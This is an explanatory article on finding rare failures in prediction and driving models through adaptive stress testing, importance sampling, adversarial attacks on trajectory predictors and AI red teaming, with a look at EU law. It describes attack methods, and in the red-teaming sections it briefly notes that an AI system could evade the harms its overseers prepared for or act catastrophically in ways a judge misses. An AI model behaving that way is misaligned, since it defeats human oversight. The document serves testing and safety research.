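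To choose waypoints, the study used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a choice of the next waypoint and wind, and each round works as follows:

1. Follow the branches that have scored well so far, with some allowance for branches that have had few tries.
2. Add a new choice at the end.
3. Fill in the rest of the flight plan at random, except that the best choice found so far goes in halfway.
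4. Run the predictor once on the complete plan, and credit the reward to every branch along the way.

A waypoint can go in infinitely many places, so the algorithm adds options at a given point in the tree only as it returns there. After 1,000 visits to that point, it may have tried about 80 options.

Moss and colleagues compared this search with three alternatives, giving each 5,000 runs of the predictor. The first drew flight plans at random from the same distributions, and the second drew them at random from the database of real routes. The third was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the most promising runs. They started it with waypoints placed very close together.

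| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real routes from the database | 0 | none |
| Random flight plans | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

Moss and colleagues estimated that the failures found by adaptive stress testing were about ten times as likely to occur as those found by random sampling. The failures found by the cross-entropy method were vastly less likely than either.

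The gap between 4,394 and 5 overstates the tree search's advantage. Random sampling needed only about twice as many runs to reach its first failure, and its worst failure was almost as severe. From about the 500th run, the tree search mostly produced variations on failures it had already found. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which developers might fix with a single input check. Some of the failures that only adaptive stress testing found were more interesting. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past where it should have ended.

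The failures also are likely only under the distributions the testers chose. The real routes produced no failures, so the flight plans that cause them may be rare in service. Moss and colleagues say someone would have to run each case through the full flight management system to learn whether it matters to an aircraft.

### When the search keeps finding the same failure

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driving model common in academic work crashed in 40% of random runs. The commercial planner didn't crash in any of 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours. After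 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing made it crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model in rounds on the error sequences that bring the truck closest to a collision. It caused a crash in only 3.1% of 300 runs and used over 20 times as much computation per crash. But its crashes were more varied and much more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for those from adaptive stress testing.

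This result is a problem for a method meant to find the most likely failure, and the balance in the reward partly explains it. A heavy penalty for runs without a crash pushes the algorithm to cause one, however improbable the events required. Warner and colleagues varied this fixed penalty in preliminary trials. At 10,000, the search caused a crash in 96% of runs, with an average log-probability of −5,360. At 500, it caused a crash in only 45% of runs, but the average log-probability was higher, at −2,465.

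The algorithm's learned sequences also pushed the other vehicle's position to the right first, even though only a leftward error was needed to cause the crash. This unnecessary step made the sequences less probable. Once the algorithm finds a sequence that works, it is unlikely to look for a different one. Because of this problem, which researchers call mode collapse, hundreds of recorded failures may come from only one or two weaknesses.

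### Learning from weaker versions of the model

For some failures, there is no useful measure of how close a test came to producing one. In 2018 experiments by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, the only signal the search received was whether a simulated human body had fallen. The body fell once in about 110,000 attempts, so the search had almost no information to guide it.

Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent. A half-trained agent falls often, and its developers see those falls during training without running extra tests. The researchers recorded whether each attempt failed, and trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated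 this until the agent failed.

They did the same with an agent that drove a simulated car, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. The table gives the number of attempts needed to find one failure, as a median across five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the median search took six minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the process was about 61 times faster. All the starting positions came from the agent's training distribution, so the falls did not depend on outlandish conditions.

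The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways, but they don't have to fail equally often. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends on the starting position x and h on the version θ. A predictor that gets h badly wrong will still rank the starting positions correctly, and the search uses only the ranking. But if the finished agent has a weakness that earlier versions didn't have, the predictor may steer the search away from the positions that expose it.

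Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the idea independently on software that brakes a simulated car. The search for failures was again much faster, taking 36 attempts on average in the harder task instead of 22,252. They also found that the predictor's quality varied a lot between training processes, because agents don't improve steadily and early failures can be a poor guide to late ones. When they added a second model, which learned the distribution of known failures and updated it during the search, the average fell to five attempts.

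### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search designed to find failures turns them up far more often than they occur in use. Testers can still estimate the true failure rate if they know how strongly the search favoured each scenario. This technique, called importance sampling, uses the same idea as the weights Lancelin and colleagues gave their copied simulations.

Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. The overall failure rate is

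p = Σ P(x) f(x)

Now suppose that the testers draw scenarios from another distribution, Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

This is the average, over scenarios drawn from Q, of the failure probability multiplied by the weight P(x)/Q(x). To estimate it, testers run n scenarios drawn from Q, add up the weights of the ones that fail, and divide by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) × f(x) is above zero. This means every scenario that can occur in use and cause a failure must have some chance of being selected.

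For example, suppose icy days make up 1% of a demand model's use, and the model fails on 10% of icy days and 0.01% of other days. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%. A tester runs 500 icy days and 500 others, then weights each icy failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary failure by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With the expected 50 icy failures and 0.05 ordinary ones, the estimate is (50 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98)/1,000, which is also about 0.11%.

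If the tester runs only icy days, the estimate will centre on 0.10% however many days are run. This breaks the condition, because failures on ordinary days have no chance of appearing. Even the half-and-half test will contain no failures on ordinary days about 19 times in 20, and its estimate will then be slightly too low on average. The other time, a single failure on an ordinary day will add 0.2 percentage points and roughly triple the estimate.

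Uesato and colleagues worked out which Q minimizes this scatter. The variance depends on the sum of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x), which is lowest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). In the example, the tester should make only about a quarter of the test days icy. Nobody knows f exactly, so they used the failure predictor instead. As long as the predictor never gives a probability of zero, its errors make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

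Estimating the failure rate took far more runs than finding a failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 33 attempts to find one fall by the humanoid, but 15,000 to be 95% sure of getting within a factor of three of its true failure rate. The same estimate took 510,000 attempts with random testing. For driving, it took 750 attempts with their method and 11,000 with random testing. Estimation takes more runs because it has to sample all the kinds of failure that contribute much to the total, while a search can stop at the first failure.

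When the predictor badly underrates some dangerous conditions, a test of limited size will often miss them, and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside and using its result if it finds at least several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. They also note that predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overstate the risk. Neither point helps if P itself is wrong, because the weights correct for the tester's choice of scenarios but not for a mistaken estimate of how often icy days occur.

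### Collisions that the planner could have avoided

Almost any driving software will crash if enough other cars surround it and drive into it. A search for collisions therefore needs to make the other drivers behave realistically and leave the software a way to avoid the crash.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system called STRIVE to do both. It targets a planner, which here means the software that predicts other vehicles' movements and decides how its own car should drive. STRIVE starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic and changes the last six.

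STRIVE changes the cars' paths indirectly, through a neural network trained on real traffic. The network represents each car's future movement as a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and can turn any code back into a path. It also estimates how probable each code is in the circumstances. These probabilities form the learned traffic prior, and codes with a high probability correspond to normal driving. STRIVE adjusts the codes by gradient descent to make some car collide with the planner's car. It penalises improbable codes, large departures from the recording, and collisions between the other cars.

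The planner may be a closed program whose gradients nobody can calculate. STRIVE therefore gives the planner's car a code too, and keeps adjusting it so that the network's path for that car matches the planner's actual path. The search follows the gradients of this imitation, which by the end was on average 1.2 metres or less from the actual path.

The recorded traffic contained no collisions, so a strict prior made it difficult to produce any. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the prior for whichever car was closest to hitting the planner's car. This weakens the prior where it matters most, because that car's driver can behave very strangely, although the car still has to obey a simple model of steering and acceleration. The prior still helped limit the attacking car's acceleration, which averaged 0.98 metres per second squared with STRIVE and 2.00 with a search that controlled one car's steering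 and acceleration without the traffic network.

STRIVE then checks whether the planner could have avoided the collision. It holds the other cars to their paths and searches for a plausible collision-free path for the planner's car. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. With a rule-based planner, the altered scenarios caused a collision 27.4% of the time, against 1.2% for the same scenes unaltered. STRIVE found a way to avoid 87% of the collisions. Head-on collisions were the most common type, and they exposed a basic flaw in the planner, which could not change lanes.

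This check searches for an escape using the exact future path of every other car, which a real driver might not be able to predict in time. The search can also miss an escape that exists. The check is still much better than counting every crash. Diffusion-based sampling found nine crashes in Warner and colleagues' truck tests, and avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of.

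### Attacks on trajectory predictors

Other researchers have attacked the prediction step alone. A trajectory predictor for road traffic uses the recent movements of nearby vehicles to forecast where they will go next. In an adversarial attack, testers alter those recent movements slightly, using the predictor's gradients to find the changes that worsen the forecast most.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked Trajectron++, a popular predictor, using 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. On the original data, its forecasts for the next 1.2 seconds were off by 0.115 metres on average. When the attack could shift the turning car's past positions by up to 0.9 metres, the average error rose to 4.045 metres.

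Most of the increase in error from the unrestricted attack came from paths that no car could have driven. They required an average acceleration of about five times gravity and turns with a radius of under five centimetres. Schumann and colleagues therefore altered the driver's acceleration and steering instead, within realistic limits, and the error was 1.030 metres. They also required the car to finish close to its original turn, because otherwise the attack may change what the car does next. If the altered car can no longer turn left, a forecast that it won't turn left is correct. With this added restriction, the average error was 0.250 metres, about twice the error on the original data.

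Schumann and colleagues found a more worrying failure by changing the target of the attack. They looked for small changes that put the turning car on course to hit the self-driving car while leaving the forecast much as before, rather than changes that maximised the error. At least 70% of these attacks succeeded, even with realistic acceleration and steering. On average, the forecasts stayed within about 0.12 metres of the original, harmless turn, which left at most 1.2 seconds before the collision. A tester who judged the attacks by the usual error score would have dismissed the most dangerous ones.

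In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three trajectory models live in an Audi at three intersections, without letting the forecasts control the car. The models forecast the Audi's own path over 20 steps. Without an attack, their errors stayed below 0.09 metres through the final step. Under the stronger of two attacks, the final error ranged from 5.3 to 8.0 metres. None of the models was consistently the most robust. At one intersection, the simplest model had a final error of 8.0 metres, compared with 5.4 for a more elaborate model, but at another the simplest model did better, with 5.3 metres compared with 6.8.

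The attacks in this study were less realistic than those in Schumann and colleagues' work, even though it used a real car. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby traffic, and the attack could change every one by up to 0.05, whatever it measured. That change is trivial for a distance in metres, but for the curvature of the lane, assuming the usual units, it is the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack could also alter the markers that show whether a nearby vehicle exists, which should only be 0 or 1. The results are relevant if something has already compromised the car's perception system, as Mohan and colleagues assume, but don't show how the models would cope with odd but genuine traffic.

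### Many cheap tests and a few real ones

Every search so far needs many runs, and running a real vehicle that often is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Testers can search in a simulator instead, but some of the failures they find will come from the simulator's flaws, and some failures of the real system will never appear.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that uses the simulator, or any other substitute that is easier to run, as a rough guide to which scenarios to test for real. It selects scenarios that look both dangerous and different from those already tested.

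To judge danger, the method first trains a model, called a surrogate, on the few real results so far. It then corrects the surrogate's predictions around each candidate scenario with results from the cheap substitute:

μ = average of (r − βs) over n nearby scenarios + average of βs over k other nearby scenarios

Here r is the surrogate's prediction of how badly the real system will do, and s is the result from the substitute. Suppose the surrogate's average prediction for the n scenarios is 0.6 and the substitute's average result on them is 0.5. On the k other nearby scenarios, the substitute averages 0.3. The n scenarios were apparently harder than is typical for the neighbourhood, so the prediction should come down. With β = 0.8, it falls to 0.6 − 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.44.

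The value of β depends on how strongly the two sets of results are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, β is near zero and the surrogate has almost no influence. The correction reduces random error in the prediction but, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge, it can't remove a bias the surrogate has learned.

To keep the tests varied, the method groups the scenarios already tested into clusters and shortlists candidates that lie far from every cluster or between two of them. It keeps those whose predicted danger is above the failure threshold and spreads the next batch of real tests across them. It then uses the results to improve the surrogate for the next round.

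Parashar and colleagues tried this on four tasks. One used a four-legged robot, with a simulation as the substitute and a limit of 30 real tests. About 60% of the tests found a failure, compared with 50% for the strongest alternative method. At a stricter threshold for severe failures, the shares were 20% and 0%. These figures are averages over only two repetitions.

Another task tested vehicle-detection software on real driving images, using computer-generated copies of the scenes as the substitute. Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed. "Spread" is the average distance between the failures found, so a higher figure means more varied failures.

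| Version | Tests that found a failure | Tests that found a severe failure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without the substitute, same number of samples | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Search for variety only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| No search for variety | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

The version that did not search for variety found the most failures, but they were bunched together and few were severe. Testers who chose that version for its high count would probably learn less from it.

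The measure of variety is only as good as the description of the scenarios. If a demand model's scenarios are described mostly by temperatures and wind speeds, two ordinary weekdays in January and July look very different. A scenario that differs from an ordinary December day only in its holiday marker looks almost the same, even though ERCOT's forecasts went wrong during Winter Storm Elliott because of how they handled holidays.

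## What does a dedicated red team add?

A failure search varies only the conditions its designers described and counts only the failures that meet their criterion. A red team can challenge both choices. Its members might ask why a demand model's test scenarios specify temperature and wind in detail but barely mention holidays. That question would have been more useful at ERCOT in December 2022 than simulating thousands more cold snaps.

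A weak failure criterion is easy to overlook. When Moss and colleagues tested an aircraft's trajectory predictor, they counted a run as a failure if the stated length of a turn didn't match its angle and radius. A path could pass that check and still lead into a mountain. The search would never report that path, however long it ran, but a pilot who looked through some of the passing runs might notice it.

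People can also question the simulator and how the model will be used. If a simulator makes each weather station fail independently, a search will assign almost no probability to losing all of them at once, although a single power cut could cause it. The harm a bad forecast does also depends on how people use it. As Winter Storm Elliott arrived, ERCOT's staff relied on more cautious wind and solar forecasts than usual, a decision that a test of the model alone would not have examined.

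*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) makes a similar distinction for military planning. A wargame tests a plan against what an enemy might do, while a red team examines the assumptions behind the plan. A failure search is closer to a wargame, and a plan can do well in a wargame while still depending on an allied army that won't hold.

### From war games to checking assumptions

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, an early 19th-century Prussian war game in which blue pieces represented Prussia's forces and red pieces the enemy's. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. After its analysts wrongly dismissed Arab troop movements before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israel created a unit called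 Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to argue against whatever Israeli intelligence believed.

The US Army began teaching this kind of self-criticism after the invasion of Iraq. Its planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and underestimated the rise of sectarian violence. In 2004 the Army founded a school to train officers to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. According to Gerber, who took one of the Army's red-team courses, red teams mainly target excessive optimism, blind spots where one department doesn't see what another knows, and "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that an enemy will act as you would. Gerber considers unexamined assumptions the most dangerous, because a whole plan can depend on a claim nobody has good evidence for.

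A red team can be right and still change nothing. Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command. In 2013 the command's planners assumed that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. The planners had acknowledged that things might go this way, but the red team's advice went no further than the planning stage because they had no process for writing formal plans without an order and weren't required to show decision-makers the alternatives. Because a former member of the red team chose these two examples, they can't show how often it was right.

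The Army closed the school in 2021, and many commands kept only "red cells" that imitate an enemy. By then the term had spread to computer security, where the US National Security Agency had used red teams since the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified systems. AI developers adopted the practice later.

### A game between the model and its red team

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, proposed including an adversary in an AI system's training. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that people won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A judge reviews a record of what the system observed and did, and marks it as catastrophic if the system made a disastrously bad decision in a situation that people can reasonably expect it to handle. The judge can assess invented situations as well as real ones,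 so training can begin before the system has acted in the world.

An image classifier is the simplest case, since each record contains one picture and one label. Suppose a car uses the classifier to recognise pedestrians. It is a catastrophe if the red team produces a clear photograph of a child crossing the road and the classifier labels it "empty road". Giving the same label to a square of grey static is not a catastrophe, because nobody could say what the right label was.

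Developers cannot test a system in every possible situation because there are far too many. A demand model that receives 24 hourly temperatures, each with 50 possible values, has about 6 × 10^40 possible inputs. With unlimited computing power, developers could run the system in every situation, add each catastrophe to the training data, and repeat until none remained. Christiano notes that this process is certain to finish if the system is a competent learner.

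Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a game, which the system has to survive before each real use:

1. The adversary builds up a situation move by move, and the system responds to each move.
2. The judge decides whether the result is a catastrophe.
3. If it is, the adversary wins. The developers add the record to the system's training data with a reward of −1, give the adversary +1, and start the series of games again.
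4. If it isn't, the adversary receives −1 and they play another game.
5. Once the adversary has failed to win throughout a series whose length the developers have chosen, the system may act once in the real world.

The adversary also learns from its rewards, so it should get better at finding catastrophes as the system gets better at avoiding them. The hope is that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, real-world conditions won't cause one either, but whether this holds depends on the adversary's skill. Even a long series of failed attempts doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate after deployment, because the adversary's scenarios aren't representative of real use. Christiano says the approach has serious problems and probably can't work on its own, though it may combine well with other techniques.

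One commenter on the post raised a more basic difficulty. The scheme assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever happens. But if the adversary can make anything happen and the judge looks only at outcomes, the adversary can always win, for instance by dropping a bridge on the car. The developers must either limit what the adversary can do or have the judge assess the system's decisions. Rempe and colleagues faced the same problem with simulated traffic, and discarded any collision they could find no way to avoid.

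The judge may also be too weak to recognize a failure, since, as Christiano points out, a powerful AI system could do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. He proposes using a team of people and AI as the judge, with the team more capable than the system in training. That condition is hard to meet for the most capable systems.

### Who is on the team, and who has to act

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six red-team exercises on language models. Technology companies ran five, and the sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. The models are old now, but the differences between the teams still matter to anyone setting up a red team.

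| Team | Usual access to the model | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Through an interface, sometimes with the safeguards removed | Six to seven months in two cases | The choice of experts can bias what they look for |
| Crowdworkers or people at an event | Through an interface only | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | They favour failures that are quick to produce |
| Other language models | Usually the model's full parameters | Depends on computing power | The program that judges the output recognises only the kinds of harm in its training data |

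Some testers with little time kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. A tester with half an hour has little reason to try something harder. Automated searches can also settle on a single way of causing a crash, apparently for a similar reason. Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a crowd more time and freer instructions, and having experts evaluate what it finds. None of the six exercises had tried this. Organisers could also pay more for a kind of failure that nobody has reported yet.

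People with different expertise notice different failures. Majumdar and colleagues would include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where people will use the system. They cite research showing that most employees who red-team for AI companies know little about areas outside their technical field, such as law, history or culture. A team testing a demand model would similarly need a meteorologist, a control-room operator and someone who maintains the software. The operator may be the only one who knows what staff do when the forecast looks wrong.

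Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal red team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer has an interest in going ahead. An outside team is more independent and so freer to recommend blocking, but it usually can't enforce its recommendation. Feffer and colleagues suggest a mixed team and a duty to disclose what the team recommended.

A red team can also be too separate from the staff who run routine tests. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls for a "very close relationship" between the two groups, so that the routine tests can cover the weaknesses the red team has found. The red team can work closely with the testers and stay independent if it shares its findings with them but doesn't report to the manager whose launch those findings could delay.

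A red team also needs someone who is obliged to respond to its findings. Gerber recommends applying to military planning a rule that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015. It requires analysts to state their main assumptions, present credible alternatives, and record why they set those alternatives aside. Planners would do the same with a red team's findings, and commanders would have to hear those findings. For a prediction model, whoever approves the release is the natural person to respond. That person could order a fix, restrict the model's use, or accept the risk, but would have to give the reason in writing. Majumdar and colleagues add that developers should check whether a fix has introduced a new problem.

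### Dark speculation

A red team's scenarios usually come without probabilities, so a manager can't easily tell which ones are worth spending money on. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing people who write detailed catastrophes with insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living. The method is designed for the most advanced AI systems, where many possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of some of them. It is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to treat the worst event so far as the worst possible. ERCOT's extreme demand scenario for the winter of 2021, which proved too low, may be an example of this problem.

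Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. One year the Treasury asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 am on a particular Tuesday. It specified the wind direction and the area of contamination. The insurers then estimated their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like this had happened in any city, but each insurer could use the details to work out which of its customers were inside the zone.

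The Treasury asked mainly about losses. Dark speculation adds an estimate of likelihood and repeats the exercise:

1. An agency, which could be a company, a charity or part of a government, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A group of underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
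4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into a figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process returns to step 2.

The calculation in step 4 multiplies each event's expected frequency, λ, by its average damage, ξ, and adds up the results. Suppose the underwriters expect a winter failure of gas supplies once in 50 years, with damage of $10 billion. It adds 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year, to the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues then compare this with an analyst who relies on past events and would think of the scenario only with probability π. On average, that analyst's error is

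(π − 1) × λ × ξ

If π is 0.25, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by an average of $150 million.

This result depends on the underwriters' figures being correct on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the damage estimates, which make the total less precise without biasing it. But if underwriters consistently overestimate imagined disasters, every new story can push the total further from the truth. The stories also mustn't overlap, or the sum will count the same disaster twice.

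Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart partly to guard against exaggeration. The writers have to make a disaster vivid and coherent, which may make readers think it more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not help write it are freer to say that its probability is close to zero. In the European Central Bank's stress test, each bank both invented a scenario and calculated the loss, and it was difficult to keep the two consistent. Separating the tasks could also help with this, but only if the underwriters get enough detail.

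A good story should also include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. The agency can then have the underwriters estimate the loss with and without that preventive step, which shows what prevention would be worth. Carpenter and colleagues propose writing more stories as long as the expected benefit of the next one exceeds the cost of writing and assessing it.

Their paper models the process mathematically but does not report a trial of it. In the model, catastrophes arrive independently, but real ones may cluster or spread from the power grid to transport and finance. Writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble the past. Publishing the stories could also help an attacker, or an AI system that avoids the kinds of harm its overseers have prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, although that makes it harder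 to pool knowledge.

For a prediction model, underwriters could estimate rough probabilities for scenarios that have none, such as the altered hurricanes that Hakim and Agrawal produced. These estimates would be expert judgements, and checking them would take decades for the rarest scenarios.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that the way companies and officials talk about AI red teaming "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them. They base this partly on the lack of an agreed definition. A 2023 US presidential order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify which flaws a team should look for, who should be on it, or what should follow from its findings. They also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks. People did the testing by hand in 20 of these papers and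 with help from AI in 42, while the other 42 used algorithmic searches or attacks on a particular part of the system. About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms on which people disagree, such as offensive language, so even what counted as a failure was open to dispute.

The six exercises strengthen the charge. All of them found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led a company to withhold its model. The companies often gave few details of their fixes, which made it hard to tell whether the fixes had worked. They published examples of the findings for only three of the exercises, and the full cost for none.

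Developers who release a model after a red-team exercise may have fixed the problems it found or had good reason to think them minor, so the release doesn't prove that the exercise was just for show. An outsider can't tell whether it was unless the developers said beforehand what would have stopped the release. Feffer and colleagues include this in a list of questions for organisers, who should state the acceptable level of risk before the exercise and name the person responsible for fixes.

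In each of the six cases, the red-team exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This supports using red teams alongside other tests, but it doesn't compare people with automated searches, and in some exercises language models did the attacking. A fair comparison would test both on the same model, with the same failure criterion and budget, and count distinct weaknesses instead of total failures.

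Majumdar and colleagues accept much of the criticism but argue that AI developers have reduced red teaming to a hunt for flaws in a finished model, when its purpose was to question a plan from the start. They would examine the whole system and its setting at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it would ask how people might come to rely on the system too much and whether the system makes its uncertainty clear. They would also continue to test the model separately.

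ERCOT's holiday error supports this wider view. It came from a software update, so a team that examined only the original model would have missed it. But widening the task also makes the first complaint harder to answer, because if a red team may question anything from the business case to the retirement plan, it is hard to say when it has finished or whether it did a good job. Even more than a narrow team, it would need the limits and success criteria that Feffer and colleagues ask for.

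### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act most clearly requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are highly capable models that could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. Their developers must conduct and document this testing to identify and reduce such risks, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

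A specialised model that forecasts weather or electricity demand isn't normally general-purpose, so this duty doesn't cover it. It may still count as a high-risk system if, for example, it serves as a safety component of a power grid. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also have protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 doesn't mention red teams, though Article 9 separately requires testing. Developers must also declare how accurate the system is, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether that means average accuracy or accuracy in extreme conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

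The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general start date, as the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union said it delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late, and developers need those standards to know how robust a system must be.

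Systems on the market before these dates don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this exemption doesn't address whether retraining a model on newly found failures would count as such a change.

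## Does retraining on discovered failures help, and does it widen the forecasts?

After testers find failures, developers usually add them to the training data and retrain the model. In most published experiments, the model then fails less often in similar situations. Whether its forecasts also become suitably wider is a separate question. People easily confuse the two because "widening the variance" can describe either the training data or the forecast.

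### Two kinds of wider variance

"Variance" can mean the variety in the training data or the predictive spread of the forecast. Adding cold snaps, holidays and faulty thermometer readings to a demand model's training data makes the data more varied than ordinary weekdays alone, but it may not make the model forecast wider ranges. It cannot do so if the model gives only point forecasts.

Developers often train point-forecast models to minimise squared error. Suppose that the outcome Y can vary even when the inputs are the same, and the model has to answer with a single number c. Its average squared error is

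E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

A model trained to minimize squared error with a single-number forecast learns to predict the average outcome, because its forecast can't change the variance of the outcomes themselves. Adding disasters to the training data may shift that average, but the model still outputs one number with no spread. To get a spread, developers need a model that outputs a distribution and a training score that rewards an accurate one, as some newer weather models have.

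### How extra stress cases distort a forecast

Even a model that outputs a distribution can learn the wrong spread. For example, a model might forecast how far demand will depart from its usual level. On ordinary days, the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On stress days, which make up 1% of the total, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. Nothing in the inputs shows which kind of day is coming, so the best forecast every day is a 99% chance of an ordinary outcome and a 1% chance of a stress outcome.

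The law of total variance gives the spread of this forecast. The overall variance is the average variance within the two kinds of day plus the variance between their means:

- **Within:** 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 2² = 1.03
- **Between:** 0.99 × 0.01 × (8 − 0)² = 0.63

The total is 1.66, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.29.

Suppose the developers add stress cases until they make up 10% of the training data. The within-group variance becomes 1.30 and the between-group variance becomes 5.76, for a total of 7.06.

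| | Real mix (1% stress) | Training mix (10% stress) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, which is also the best point forecast | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 1.29 | 2.66 |
| Probability of an outcome above 4 | 1.0% | 9.8% |

The forecast is now much wider, but it overstates the risk, giving a chance of almost one in ten to an event that happens on one day in a hundred. An operator who starts a reserve power plant whenever that chance exceeds 5% would start it every day. A point forecast also gets worse, with its root-mean-square error in real use rising from 1.29 to 1.48. At 0.80, it is too high for ordinary days and still 7.2 too low for a typical stress day.

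Developers can correct this by weighting each training case by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the training set. A stress case gets a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and an ordinary case gets 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. In a training set of 10,000 cases, the 1,000 stress cases then count as 100 and the 9,000 ordinary ones as 9,900, which matches the real mix. The probability of exceeding 4 returns to 1%, and the standard deviation to 1.29. Testers use the same importance weights to estimate a failure rate from a biased search.

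After this correction, the extra stress cases still help the model learn what a stress day is like without overstating how often one occurs. With 100 extra cases, it can estimate the average stress outcome with a standard error of about 0.2, and with 1,000, about 0.06.

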